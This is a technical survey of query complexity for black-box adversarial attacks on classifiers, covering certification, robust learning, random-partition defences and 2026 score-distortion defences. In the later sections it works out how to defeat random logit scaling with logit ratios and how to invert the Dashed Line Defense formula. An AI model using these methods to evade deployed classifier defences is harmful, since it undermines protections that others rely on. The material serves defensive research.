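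The ellipsoids of a quadratic network are convex, and the worst-case bound for convex sets in 500 dimensions is about 10^189 queries at a tolerance of 10 per cent. But an attacker who knows that the boundary is an ellipsoid can recover it almost exactly with about 2.5 million queries, then compute offline the smallest Euclidean change that evades the classifier. The family of all convex sets is much harder to attack because it also contains sets with a small flat cut in any direction.

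The lower bound of d queries can fail for a smaller family of classifiers. Suppose the attacker knows that a filter uses only one of 500 features and lets a message through if that feature falls by one unit. The attacker can lower half of the features at once and learn from the filter's answer which half contains the right one. Repeating this on the remaining candidates finds the feature in at most nine queries.

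For linear classifiers, one can also work out the average case directly. Let the inputs be random points on the unit sphere in 500 dimensions, all with true label −1. Suppose the learner's plane misclassifies a cap that covers 1 per cent of the sphere and lies in a uniformly random direction, and the attacker can move inputs by the height of the cap. The earlier count for a single cap used only the directions in which a map pushes its inputs, so it also applies here and gives a lower bound of about 240 queries.

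The upper bound comes from an attack that queries one very distant point along each coordinate axis. That far out, the plane's offset from the origin hardly matters, so each answer reveals the sign of one coordinate of the cap's direction. As in the spheres task, these signs are enough to exceed half of the white-box optimum. The query complexity at the standard α and κ is therefore between about 240 and 500. The attack in the spheres task needed about twice as many queries because the errors were confined to a thin shell, and the attacker first had to find an error.

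Głuch and Urbanke conjecture that on natural tasks, linear classifiers withstand at most polynomially many queries in d. The random plane is consistent with this, since the number of queries it withstands grows in proportion to d. But on the two intervals, a linear classifier withstands none, because the attacker already knows the boundary's orientation.

### Parameters and VC dimension

Głuch and Urbanke see a strong connection between query complexity and a classifier's degrees of freedom, roughly the number of parameters that describe it. They add that query complexity can be far larger than the VC dimension, which therefore can't express this connection. The VC dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible combination. Głuch and Urbanke give no example, but the ring of 1,024 places with a single error is one. No classifier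 in that family errs at two places, so the VC dimension is 1, but an attacker who wants 90 per cent of the optimum needs 1,013 queries.

The same example also shows that the number of parameters does not determine how many queries an attacker needs. A single number, the position of the error, describes the classifier. Adding the outer ring changes neither the parameter count nor the VC dimension, but the attacker then needs only ten queries.

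VC dimension can also greatly overestimate the number of queries needed. Suppose a classifier labels a number x by the sign of sin(ax), with an unknown a between 0 and 1. Querying x = 2π, 4π, 8π and so on gives the binary digits of a one after another, so 20 queries determine a to within a millionth. But the family's VC dimension is infinite, because every sequence of digits is possible and so any number of these points can be labeled in every combination. The number of parameters, which is one, is a better guide here to how many queries are needed.

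| Classifier | Parameters | VC dimension | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, two intervals | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Plane in a random direction, d = 500 | about 500 | about 500 | 240 to 500 |
| Sign of sin(ax) | 1 | infinite | about 20 are enough |
| One error on a ring, α = 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1,013 |
| The same with an outer ring | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Nearest neighbour, long intervals, z = 10, α = 1/2 | 2m | order m | 0 |

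The parameter count gives a useful upper limit on the queries needed when the attacker can find each parameter by repeated halving, as it can for lines, planes and ellipsoids. On the ring without the outer ring, no query splits the possibilities evenly, so the limit doesn't hold. The count also gives no lower limit, because nearest neighbour on the intervals stores 2m positions that the attacker doesn't know, yet a straight push reaches more than half of the optimum without finding any of them.

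## Certifying and attacking given inputs

On the two intervals, an attacker can reach half of the optimum without querying because it is allowed to skip many vulnerable inputs. Ashtiani and colleagues study an attacker that receives a list of inputs and must find an adversarial example for every input that has one, whichever classifier from a known family it faces. They also study a certifier, such as a customer who queries a vendor's classifier to measure its adversarial risk.

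The ordinary risk is easy to measure. The certifier draws random labelled inputs, queries the classifier once on each and counts the mistakes. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,060 inputs are enough to estimate the risk to within 0.05 with 99 per cent confidence, for any classifier. For the adversarial risk, the certifier must also find out, for each input, whether any of infinitely many permitted moves changes the classifier's answer.

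### The margin of a classifier

Ashtiani and colleagues count success by the corrupted-instance condition. An input then adds to the adversarial risk if the classifier mislabels it or if it lies in the classifier's margin, where some permitted move changes the classifier's own answer:

margin(f) = { x : f(x′) ≠ f(x) for some x′ within ε of x }

AR(f, ε) = P[ X is in the error set or in the margin ]

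The margin doesn't depend on true labels, so unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate its probability. But the certifier can't calculate the adversarial risk from only the probabilities of the error set and the margin. Ashtiani and colleagues construct two classifiers that each mislabel a third of inputs and have a third of inputs in their margin. In one classifier, the mislabelled inputs are the same as those in the margin, so the adversarial risk is 1/3. In the other, the two sets overlap only partly, and the risk is 1/2.

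A family of classifiers is certifiable if a fixed query budget, set only by the desired accuracy and confidence, is enough for every classifier in the family and every data distribution. (The published definition gives the certifier unlabelled inputs, but it needs true labels to notice ordinary mistakes.)

### Witness sets

A witness set for an input x is a set of points at which the classifier's answers determine whether x is in the margin. If every input has a witness set of at most k points, the certifier can query those points for each input in its sample, so the family is certifiable.

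For thresholds on a line, the three points x − ε, x and x + ε are enough. A threshold classifier changes its answer only once, so x is in the margin exactly when the answers at x − ε and x + ε differ. With a threshold of 0.505 and ε = 0.05, the certifier sees the following:

| Input x | Answer at x − 0.05 | Answer at x | Answer at x + 0.05 | In the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −1 | −1 | −1 | no |
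| 0.48 | −1 | −1 | +1 | yes |
| 0.53 | −1 | +1 | +1 | yes |
| 0.60 | +1 | +1 | +1 | no |

An input adds to the adversarial risk if any of its three answers differs from its true label. Checking 1,060 inputs this way takes 3,180 queries. A certifier that adapts its queries needs only 12. The answers switch from −1 to +1 at most once across the sorted points, so it can sort all 3,180 points and find the switch by repeated halving. Certifying a list of inputs together can therefore take far fewer queries than certifying each one separately.

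When the classifiers are half-planes and a move is measured by the sum of the changes to the two coordinates, the witness set is x and the four corners of the diamond around it. Any half-plane that reaches into the diamond contains a corner, as in the corner search against convex filters.

Intervals on a line are harder. Suppose the classifier answers +1 inside some interval and −1 elsewhere. If the interval can be arbitrarily short, it can fit between the points of any finite set of queries, so no finite witness set exists. If it is at least 0.02 long and ε = 0.05, seven points are enough: x and the points 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 away on either side. The input is in the margin if the seven answers are not all the same, and outside it otherwise.

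Ashtiani and colleagues also give a general condition. For each classifier in the family, take the set of points within reach of x that it labels +1 and the set that it labels −1. Their theorem states that a finite witness set exists if only finitely many of these sets are minimal, meaning that they contain no smaller one. The proof also assumes that each set contains a minimal one. Open intervals satisfy the condition as stated, because each contains a shorter one and so none within reach is minimal. But for any finite number of queries, some interval contains none of the queried points.

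### What no query budget can certify

Ashtiani and colleagues prove that deterministic certifiers can no longer certify half-planes when moves are measured by Euclidean distance. The region of allowed moves is then a disc instead of a diamond, and a half-plane can cut off a sliver of the disc between any two queried points. They leave open whether randomization would help.

A certifier limited to q queries can do little better than guess against a random boundary, even if it tosses coins. Suppose all the data lie at a single input, so that the adversarial risk is either 0 or 1. The boundary lies in a random direction from that input, at a distance either just below or just above ε with equal probability. For any fixed sequence of coin tosses, the certifier has fewer than 2^q possible query points across all branches of its strategy. As the two distances approach each other, the probability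 that any of those points lies between the two possible boundaries falls to zero. The certifier then almost always gets the same answers in both cases, so it is wrong about half the time.

A tolerant certifier may report any value between the adversarial risk for moves of length ε and the risk for moves of length (1 + γ)ε, apart from sampling error. This tolerance makes half-planes certifiable again. The certifier queries the corners of a regular polygon that fits between the circles of radius ε and (1 + γ)ε around x. A half-plane that reaches the inner disc must contain a corner, and a corner whose label differs from that of x is an adversarial example at the longer distance. The polygon needs 8 corners for a tolerance of 10 per cent, 23 for 1 per cent and 223 for 0.01 per cent.

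The number of corners grows quickly with the dimension. With a tolerance of 10 per cent in 500 dimensions, a fixed set of points within reach would need about 10^189 points, the same number as in the worst-case bound for convex filters. A certifier that adapts its queries can instead use line searches to estimate the separating plane in about 5,000 queries.

Tolerance does not help if the difficulty doesn't arise at the edge of the permitted range. Suppose each classifier in a family answers +1 at one point of the plane and −1 everywhere else. The family's VC dimension is only 1, but it is impossible to determine with finitely many queries whether the point is close to x or far away. An attacker has the same problem, so such a classifier can have an adversarial risk of 1 and still be practically safe from anyone who has to find the point by querying.

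Any certificate based on queries therefore needs some assumption about the classifier. For example, *Certifying Adversarial Robustness of Quantum Classifiers under Known-Readout Query Access* (2026) assumes the readout is known and uses measurement statistics to bound the smallest harmful change.

### From an attacker to a learner

Ashtiani and colleagues call an attacker perfect if it finds an adversarial example for every given input that has one. They call it proper if it queries only points within reach of those inputs, and efficient if the number of queries grows at most linearly with the number of inputs. They prove that a family of classifiers with a perfect, proper and efficient attacker is easy to learn robustly. A low VC dimension alone gives no comparable guarantee, since the general bound they cite can grow exponentially with that dimension.

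The theorem also assumes that some classifier in the family has zero adversarial risk and that the family is properly compressible. This second condition means that a fixed rule can use only about v · log n of n labelled examples, where v is the VC dimension, to rebuild a member of the family that fits all n. For thresholds, the largest input labelled −1 and the smallest labelled +1 are enough. Under these assumptions, the learner reaches an adversarial risk of η with on the order of t · log² t examples, where t = v/η².

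The construction uses the attacker's failed queries as training data:

1. The learner takes n labelled inputs and a classifier from the family that withstands every permitted move on all of them.
2. It runs the attacker against this classifier. The attacker finds nothing, but it queries up to C points around each input, and the classifier gives each of them that input's label.
3. The learner adds these points to its examples. Any other classifier in the family that fits the enlarged list would give the attacker the same answers, so the attacker would find nothing there either. Because the attacker is perfect, there is nothing to find.
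4. The learner compresses the enlarged list. Some of the points it keeps may be the attacker's queries. It replaces each of these by the training input it belongs to, with a few bits to say which query it was. Running the attacker again recovers the query.

The learner can therefore rebuild its classifier from a few of the original examples, and a standard theorem on compression implies that the classifier will probably be robust on new inputs too. For half-planes, when the attacker can move each input anywhere within a diamond around it, the extra points are the diamond's corners. A line that correctly separates 100 inputs and their 400 corners is robust at all 100 inputs.

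A counting argument shows that the theorem needs neither compressibility nor a perfectly robust classifier. An attacker that queries only within reach can stop at the first answer that differs from the true label, because that point is already an adversarial example. Whether a labelled input is vulnerable therefore depends on the classifier's answers at no more than C + 1 fixed points. For n inputs, there are at most (C + 1)n such points, which a family of VC dimension v can label in at most about ((C + 1)n)^v ways. This is far below 2^n for large n, so a random sample represents the adversarial risk of all classifiers in the family at once. The number of examples needed grows roughly like v · log C. Efficiency follows automatically, since an attacker with a finite query limit for one input can attack a list one input at a time.

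The contrapositive of the theorem is that if robust learning needs many examples, no attacker can find every adversarial example with few queries. Ashtiani and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of robust learning may therefore matter less against attackers with a query budget. This is too optimistic as a security guarantee, because the theorem rules out only attackers who find every adversarial example. An attacker who finds 90 per cent of them may still need very few queries.

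Robust learning can be easy even when no perfect attacker exists. With Euclidean moves, no finite number of queries is enough for a perfect attack on half-planes, but half-planes are easy to learn robustly because their margins also form a family of finite VC dimension. The theorem covers only the number of examples needed. Finding a robust classifier in the first step may still take a great deal of computation, and the learner has to know which moves are permitted.

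Tolerance makes learning easier as well. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022) compare a learner's risk at distance ε with the best achievable risk at distance (1 + γ)ε. For data of dimension d, the number of examples needed grows like d · v · log(1 + 1/γ), up to logarithmic factors. This resembles v · log C, where C is the number of points needed to cover a ball at resolution γ. In *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025) give a simpler learner for which the number of examples needed is also linear in v. They report that, without tolerance, the best known learners still need exponentially many examples.

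### Learning from an attack oracle

In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) study a learner that doesn't know which moves are permitted. The learner can call a perfect attack oracle, which takes a complete classifier and a labelled input and either returns a harmful move or confirms that none exists. The oracle is thus a white-box attacker. Montasser and colleagues count the learner's calls to this oracle, whereas Ashtiani and colleagues count the attacker's queries to the classifier.

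The simplest algorithm gives the oracle its current classifier and each training example in turn. Whenever the oracle returns a successful attack, the algorithm adds the perturbed example to its data with the correct label and updates the classifier. It stops after a full pass without a successful attack. The number of successful attacks is at most the family's Littlestone dimension, which is the most mistakes an optimal learner can make when examples arrive one at a time in the worst order.

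For a family of 1,024 thresholds, the Littlestone dimension is 10, because the learner can choose each classifier so that a mistake rules out at least half of the remaining candidates. With 100 training examples, the algorithm finishes after at most 11 passes, or 1,100 calls. Montasser and colleagues prove that any learner needs about five calls in the worst case, even if it knows the data distribution. The number of examples a second algorithm uses doesn't depend on the Littlestone dimension, but the number of calls it makes can be exponential in the VC dimension.

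If the threshold can be any real number, the Littlestone dimension is infinite, and no fixed number of oracle calls is enough. When ε is known, certifying an input for the same family takes only three queries. The only difficulty is not knowing the permitted moves, and partial knowledge removes it. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner, 2023) shows that finite VC dimension is enough if the possible sets of moves are nested, such as balls of unknown radius. If some classifier in the family is perfectly robust, the learner doesn't need the oracle. It can choose the classifier that withstands the largest moves on its sample, which for thresholds is the one halfway between the two classes.

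Real attack programs sometimes miss adversarial examples. When an oracle is imperfect in this way, Montasser and colleagues guarantee robustness only against future attacks by the same fixed attacker. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) acknowledges that a different attack might still defeat the classifier.

Under the error-region condition, the learner also needs the true labels around its training inputs. Gourdeau and colleagues let it query these labels one point at a time. For conjunctions with uniform random inputs and an attacker who may flip ρ features, Gourdeau gives a lower bound of order 2^ρ queries, or about a million for 20 flips. A stronger oracle returns a nearby point where the proposed classifier is wrong, or confirms that there is none. This makes robust learning possible for any data distribution if the oracle covers the attacker's whole range.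 If the oracle covers a smaller radius, robust learning for any distribution is impossible for many families of classifiers, however large the training set.

### One input against the whole distribution

For nearest neighbour with noisy labels, the number of queries needed to attack one input can be very different from the number needed to attack the whole distribution. In the earlier example on the two lines, 10 per cent of the training labels were wrong and an attacker could move an input by 20 sample spacings. To attack one given input, the attacker queries points along its line within that distance. Each query has about a one in ten chance of landing next to a wrongly labelled sample, so the attacker needs about ten queries on average, however long the lines are.

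By contrast, the earlier lower bound for a map over the whole distribution was about 35,000 queries when each line has a million samples, and the bound grows with the length of the lines. Searching stretch by stretch would take a few hundred thousand queries.

Ten queries would not be enough for Ashtiani and colleagues, who require the attacker to succeed every time. A mislabelled sample between two correctly labelled ones can affect an arbitrarily short stretch of the line, so no finite number of queries guarantees success.

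The reverse happens with a learned straight line on the two intervals. Głuch and Urbanke's attacker needs no queries there, but if a given input lies almost exactly ε from the learned line, a perfect attacker may need arbitrarily many queries to determine whether the line is within ε.

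## Adding randomness to a trained classifier

The query bounds for nearest neighbour and quadratic networks rely on uncertainty in the classifier that comes from the random training set. A defender can also add uncertainty after training. In 2019 Głuch and Urbanke proposed a way to do this for any accurate classifier f.

They started from randomised smoothing, an established method that adds random noise to an input many times and returns the label f gives most often. Smoothing can make an accurate classifier much less accurate. Suppose the data lie on two discs of radius 1 whose centres are 4 apart, and f classifies all the data correctly by labelling the left disc −1 and everything else +1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5, even a point at the centre of the left disc stays inside it only 20 per cent of the time. The smoothed classifier therefore labels every input +1 and mislabels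 half the data.

Głuch and Urbanke avoid this by averaging only over data, and only within small regions. Let s be the smallest distance between inputs of different classes.

1. The defender divides the input space at random into cells of diameter less than s.
2. To classify x, it looks up the cell that contains x.
3. It returns the label that f gives to most of the data in that cell.

Because the cells are smaller than the gap between the classes, each cell contains data of only one class. The new classifier g mislabels a cell only if f mislabels at least half of the data in it. The cells that g mislabels therefore hold at most twice as much data as f mislabels, so the risk of g is at most twice that of f. It reaches this limit only if the mistakes of f fill almost exactly half of every cell they occur in. If they are spread thinly over all cells, g makes no mistakes.

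### How often a move crosses a wall

An attack on a correctly labelled input can succeed only if it moves the input into another cell. The simplest partition is a grid of cubes with a random offset. A cube of diameter s has sides of length s/√d, so a move of length ε' along one axis crosses a wall with probability √d·ε'/s. A diagonal move of the same length can cross walls in any of the d directions, and the probability that it crosses at least one can be up to d·ε'/s.

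Round cells treat all directions alike. Suppose the defender drops balls of diameter s at random places, one after another, and each ball claims whatever space the earlier ones left free. Two nearby points end up in different cells exactly when the first ball to cover either of them misses the other. By comparing the volumes of two overlapping balls, one finds that this happens with probability of about

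1.6 · √d · ε'/s

for two points at distance ε'. Głuch and Urbanke take a bound of this order from earlier work on random partitions.

An attacker who knows the partition can aim at the nearest wall. The probability that some wall lies within ε' of an input is about 4d·ε'/s when this value is small. Keeping the partition secret therefore gains a factor of order √d.

### From one input to a query bound

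In 2021 Głuch and Urbanke stated that the defended classifier has a query complexity of at least order s/(√d·ε'). They call this a simple rephrasing of the 2019 result. Part of the derivation from that result is easy to fill in.

Suppose an attacker sends q altered versions of one input x, each within ε' of it. As with the single error on the ring, the attacker could have written these points down in advance as long as every answer is the correct label. Each of these points lies in a different cell from x with probability of at most about 1.6·√d·ε'/s. Adding up the queries and averaging over inputs gives

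P(the attack succeeds) ≤ 2R(f) + 1.6 · q · √d · ε'/s

The second term reaches 1 at about 0.6·s/(√d·ε') queries, which is the order that Głuch and Urbanke state.

This bound covers attacks near one input, but query complexity concerns a map for the whole distribution, built from queries anywhere in the space. An attacker can't predict the classifier's answers in the region between the two classes, so queries there can give information about the cell walls. If the cells are cubes, a single random offset of d numbers determines every wall, and the attacker could find each number with about 20 queries by binary search, provided the answer changes somewhere along each axis. If the cells are round, walls that are far apart are nearly independent, and a full proof would have to use this independence.

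The relative target causes a more serious problem. Suppose g mislabels 1 per cent of inputs, and ε' is so small that even an attacker with full knowledge can raise the error rate only to 1.5 per cent. An attacker who leaves every input unchanged then already achieves two thirds of the white-box optimum, so the query complexity is zero. But the formula grows without limit as ε' shrinks. The query complexity is also zero if f never errs and the cells are slightly smaller than the gap, because there are no errors to find. The theorem is stated for every ε', but it can't hold for all of them. The absolute bound above still holds for attackers who query only near the inputs they attack.

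### The size of the protected moves

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. With a constant of 1 in the formula, a guarantee of 1,000 queries requires

ε' = s / (1,000 · √3,072) ≈ 0.00002 · s

This is generous to the defence, because keeping the second term of the absolute bound below 10 per cent for 1,000 queries requires ε' to be about 16 times smaller still.

If the numbers lie between 0 and 1, no two images are more than √3,072 ≈ 55 apart, so s can't exceed 55 and ε' can't exceed 0.001. In an ordinary 8-bit image, the smallest change to one number is 1/255, or about 0.004. Even with the largest possible gap between the classes, the formula guarantees only 255 queries against an attacker who changes one colour value of one pixel by one step.

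The formula does no better on the concentric spheres. For a single cap of errors in 500 dimensions and moves of length 0.104, an undefended classifier withstands about 240 queries, while the formula with s = 0.3 gives 0.13 queries.

### Secrecy, separation and cost

The defender must draw the partition once, keep it secret and use it for every query. At ε' = 0.00002·s in 3,072 dimensions, a move chosen without knowledge of the partition crosses a wall for about one input in 600. If the partition leaks, about one input in five has a wall within reach. A crossing is harmless if the neighbouring cell has the same label.

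The classes also have to be separated by a gap whose size the defender knows. If the defender chooses larger cells to protect against larger moves, some cells will contain both classes. Głuch and Urbanke show that the risk is then at most twice the risk of f plus twice the share of data one would have to remove to restore the gap. If that share is 3 per cent, the bound rises by 6 percentage points.

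The hardest requirement is computing the majority in each cell. The defender doesn't need labels for this, but does need several samples in every cell that holds a noticeable share of the data. On the inner sphere in 500 dimensions, a partition into cells of diameter 0.3 has more than 10^400 cells, so nearly every new input would fall into a cell with no samples. If the data lie on a low-dimensional surface, the partition needs far fewer cells, and the bound against an attacker who knows the partition depends on the dimension of the surface instead of d.

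Głuch and Urbanke also describe a version that needs less computation, in which the defender draws random points from the cell and labels them with f. The number of points grows only with the logarithm of the number of cells, but for the sphere that still means on the order of 1,000 evaluations of f per answer. The proof also no longer applies, because an accurate classifier can behave arbitrarily at points that aren't data. In 2021 they hoped that someone would find an efficient defence that withstands a number of queries exponential in d, which they thought would arguably solve the problem of adversarial examples.

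### A new partition for every query

The 2019 result applies to a defender who draws a new partition before each answer. Earlier answers then contain no information about the current partition, so every attempt has the same small chance of success, no matter how many came before. If the defender redraws only after every k queries, the guaranteed distance shrinks by a factor of k.

The classifier is then no longer a fixed function, so the definition of query complexity doesn't apply. An attacker can repeat the same altered input until a wall happens to fall in the right place. In the example with 3,072 dimensions, this takes at least about 600 attempts on average for an input that g otherwise labels correctly. A user who submits the same image twice may also get two different labels.

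### Changing the scores but not the label

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks that may move a 32-by-32 image by a Euclidean distance of 1. At that distance, the random-partition formula guarantees at most one query. The defences the paper compares have no such guarantee, but measurably reduce the success of existing attacks.

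These defences target attackers who use confidence scores. The Square attack, for example, changes random square patches of an image and keeps the changes that narrow the margin, the top class's lead over the runner-up. Against an undefended network it often needs only about 100 queries. If the defender distorts the scores, the attacker keeps the wrong changes.

Three defences published in 2026 distort the scores without changing the label. The error set therefore stays the same, and so does the query complexity as Głuch and Urbanke define it, since their attacker sees only labels. At best, such a defence makes the scores useless, so the attacker has to rely on labels alone. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, accept this limit because attacks that use only labels typically need thousands of queries.

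### Random scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues multiply a network's logits (the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities) by a random factor redrawn for every query. With factors between 0.5 and 1,000, the success rate of the Square attack on a CIFAR-10 network fell from 100 to 43 per cent within 10,000 queries. On an ImageNet network, it fell from 100 to 49 per cent. The random factor also makes the probabilities less reliable for honest users. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 2.7 to 4.5 per cent.

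An attacker who knows that the randomness is new each time can send every image several times and average the answers. Dashtbani and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with up to 1,000 search steps, so averaging ten answers took up to 10,000 queries:

| Defence | Attack success, one answer per step | Average of ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the input (0.01) | 57% | 83% |
| Noise added to the logits | 57% | 70% |
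| Noise added inside the network | 59% | 72% |
| Logits scaled by 0.5 to 10 | 40% | 55% |
| Logits scaled by 0.5 to 1,000 | 36% | 43% |

Random scaling holds up best in this test, but dividing one difference between logits by another is a more obvious attack on it than averaging. The same factor multiplies all logits, so it cancels in the ratio. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1, the top class leads the others by 2 and 4, and the ratio is 0.5. Scaling by 7 changes the leads to 14 and 28 but leaves the ratio at 0.5. The ratio falls to zero as the image approaches the boundary with the runner-up, so an attacker can minimise it instead of the margin. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the attacker sees the scaled logits, so one answer is enough to compute the ratio. An attacker who uses it would therefore probably succeed more often than the table shows.

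### Traps in the margin

A deterministic defence always gives the same output for the same input, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a query and averaging the results. AAA, an earlier defence of this kind from 2022, alters the margin the attacker sees so that it rises and falls in waves, and a search for a smaller margin gets stuck in a trough. Dashtbani and colleagues defeated it with an attack that reverses direction whenever it stops making progress. On CIFAR-10 this raised the success rate of the Square attack from 46 to 81 per cent, although successful attacks took about 2,900 queries on average instead of 115.

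Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) found the same weakness and designed a replacement in *Dashed Line Defense*. Their defence divides the range of possible margins into intervals of length τ and cuts each interval into narrow stripes. As the true margin rises, the reported margin alternates between rising in one stripe and falling in the next. With their settings of τ = 6 and h = 0.3, a true margin of 3.00 is reported as 3.90, and a true margin of 3.06 as 0.88. An attacker comparing the reported values concludes that the second image is much closer to being misclassified, although it is slightly further away.

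They tested four versions of the Square attack with 2,500 queries on 1,000 ImageNet images. For one of their three networks, the share of images that it still classified correctly was as follows:

| Version of the attack | No defence | AAA (sine version) | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Reverses direction when stuck | 5.9% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Sometimes accepts a worse image | 36.4% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
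| Accepts worse images, less often over time | 58.1% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

The last version is the most effective against the new defence, but it is a weak attack in general. It leaves 58.1 per cent accuracy even on the undefended network, so the 60.9 per cent accuracy with the defence is poor evidence of what a strong attacker would achieve.

A much stronger attack follows from the formula for the defence. Within each interval, the rising stripes report values in the upper 70 per cent and the falling stripes report values in the lower 30 per cent. The two ranges don't overlap, so the reported value reveals which kind of stripe it came from. If D is the reported margin and b is the largest multiple of τ not above it, the true margin is

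b + (D − b − hτ)/(1 − h) if D − b is greater than hτ

b + (hτ − D + b)/h otherwise

For D = 3.90 this gives 2.1/0.7 = 3.00, and for D = 0.88 it gives 0.92/0.3, or about 3.06. So an attacker who knows τ and h can undo the distortion after every query and run the standard attack as if there were no defence. None of the four versions that Fu and colleagues tested undoes the distortion this way.

They also prove two theorems about a variant that chooses between the rising and the falling value at random, one for the standard attack and one for the attack that reverses direction. Both assume that the original margin is at least τ and that no single step changes the margin by more than e. The standard attack then succeeds with probability at most p^⌊(τ − e)/e⌋, even with unlimited queries, where p is the probability of choosing the rising value. For p = 1/2 and e = 0.6, this bound is 1 in 512.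 In the experiment, the standard attack succeeded against this variant on about 30 per cent of images, so either the assumptions must fail for many real images or e must be much larger. The second theorem gives a lower bound on the average number of reversals. Neither theorem covers an attacker who inverts the formula.

### Scores that point the wrong way

Javeri and colleagues choose the distortion separately for each input. Their defence computes how the network's scores respond to changes in the input, then adjusts the returned probabilities so that the direction an attacker would infer from them is as far as possible from the one that actually reduces the margin. It keeps the top label and limits how much the probabilities change in total. Each answer takes about 15 per cent longer to compute.

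With 1,000 queries, the Square attack succeeded on 31 per cent of CIFAR-10 images with the new defence, compared with 99 per cent without a defence, 47 per cent with random scaling and 43 per cent with AAA. But AAA did better on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, where the attack succeeded on 27 per cent of images, compared with 34 per cent with the new defence.

They tested the transformer against two attacks designed for other defences. Averaging ten answers succeeded on 24 per cent of images, and reversing direction succeeded on 30 per cent. Both figures are below the 34 per cent for the ordinary Square attack, so if the permitted changes were the same, these attacks weren't a harder test. Averaging could hardly have helped, because a deterministic defence always returns the same answer to the same query. An attack designed for this distortion would be more informative.

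Javeri and colleagues support the design with two theorems. One gives an upper bound on how far an attacker who estimates gradients remains from a point where the search would stop, and the distortion raises this bound. But a higher upper bound doesn't prove that the attack is slower. Fu and colleagues make the same objection to the published analysis of input noise, which gives upper bounds, although a defence needs lower bounds.

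The other theorem does give a lower bound, on the probability that an attacker misjudges a single random step. For very small steps, this probability is at least the angle between the true and apparent directions, divided by 180 degrees. On ImageNet, many measured angles were near 50 degrees, so the attacker would misjudge at least about 28 per cent of steps. The attacker could still judge up to 72 per cent correctly, so the randomness slows a random search but doesn't necessarily stop it.

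## Does higher accuracy give more security?

Random partitions add uncertainty to a classifier after training. Głuch and Urbanke also prove a bound for unmodified classifiers, and it improves with accuracy. Under the conditions of their Theorem 4, a learner with a risk of about 2^(−k) withstands a number of queries proportional to k. However, those conditions restrict where the errors fall, and trained image networks appear to violate this restriction.

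The theorem considers the classifier that a learner returns on a random training set, and assumes the following:

1. At every point within ε of the data, the classifier is wrong with probability at most C · δ over random training sets.
2. On at least 99 per cent of training sets, the white-box optimum is at least η.
3. On at least 99 per cent of training sets, the risk is at most δ.

At the standard α and κ, the query complexity is then at least

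log₂( η / (3Cδ) )

The factor C compares the probability of an error at the worst point an attacker can reach with the probability at an average data point. If errors are equally likely everywhere within reach, C is 1. If every training set produces an error at the same reachable point, the probability of an error there is 1, so C is at least 1/δ and the bound gives no guarantee.

### The proof

Any perturbation map chosen in advance moves each input x to a point within ε of x. By condition 1, that point lies in the error set for at most a fraction Cδ of training sets. On average over training sets, the map therefore sends a random input into the error set with probability at most Cδ.

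Now discard the training sets that violate condition 2 or 3, which make up at most 2 per cent. This can raise the average to at most Cδ/0.98. On each remaining training set, a successful map has to carry at least η/2 into the error set. By Markov's inequality, it does so on at most a share 2Cδ/(0.98η) of them. An attacker who succeeds on 99 per cent of all training sets must succeed on at least 97 per cent of the remaining ones, so Theorem 1 gives

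log₂( 0.97 · 0.98 · η / (2Cδ) )

which is slightly more than the stated bound.

The proof uses condition 3 only to discard training sets, so one can drop it. It also needs condition 1 only on average over inputs. Let V be the success of the best zero-query attack, averaged over training sets. V is at most Cδ, and the same steps give a lower bound of

log₂( 0.49 · η / V )

In this form, the bound no longer includes the ordinary risk. It depends on how much more an attacker with full knowledge achieves than one who makes no queries. Higher accuracy helps only if it also makes the remaining errors harder to predict.

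### What an accurate classifier gains

With C = 1, halving the error rate adds one query to the bound. The middle column below shows this for η = 1, the most favourable case.

| Error rate | Theorem 4, queries anywhere | Queries only within ε of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 | 7.8 |
| 1% | 5.1 | 96 |
| 0.1% | 8.4 | 978 |
| 0.01% | 11.7 | 9,798 |

A guarantee of 100 queries would require an error rate of about 3 × 10^−31, which nobody could confirm by testing. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 50,000 test inputs, one can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its error rate is below 0.006 per cent. Even with C = 1, this bound supports a guarantee of only 13 queries.

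The right-hand column assumes that the attacker queries only points within ε of the data, which a service could in principle enforce by rejecting inputs unlike its data. The earlier argument about rare answers then applies with a rare-answer probability of Cδ, so the attacker needs at least 0.98/(Cδ) − 2/η queries. Halving the error rate roughly doubles this lower bound.

Without the restriction, the logarithm is unavoidable. In the earlier example of one error among 1,024 places, with the outer ring, Cδ is 1/1,024. If the cluster under attack holds half of the data, η is 1/2 and Theorem 4 gives a bound of eight queries, while the true number is nine. So no other proof from the same conditions could give a much higher bound.

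### The quadratic network on the spheres

Głuch and Urbanke apply Theorem 4 to the quadratic network for moves of length 0.1. They do not derive its conditions from the training procedure. Instead, they make several assumptions:

- The risk lies between δ/2 and 2δ, except on a share δ of training sets.
- The risk is not too small for the dimension: δ is at least 2^(−cd) for some constant c.
- The probability of an error at a point depends only on the point's distance from the origin.
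- Errors are equally likely on both spheres.
- Points within 0.1 of the data are at most C times as likely to be errors as data points, where C is a constant.

The first assumption limits the average risk to 3δ. By symmetry, this also limits the probability of an error at each data point, and the limit for nearby points is 3Cδ. From the isoperimetric inequality, Głuch and Urbanke get a white-box optimum of at least 1/5. The resulting bound is

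log₂( (1/5) / (9Cδ) )

For δ = 10^−20 and C = 1, this gives 61 queries. Using Theorem 4 directly with η = 1/2 gives 64.

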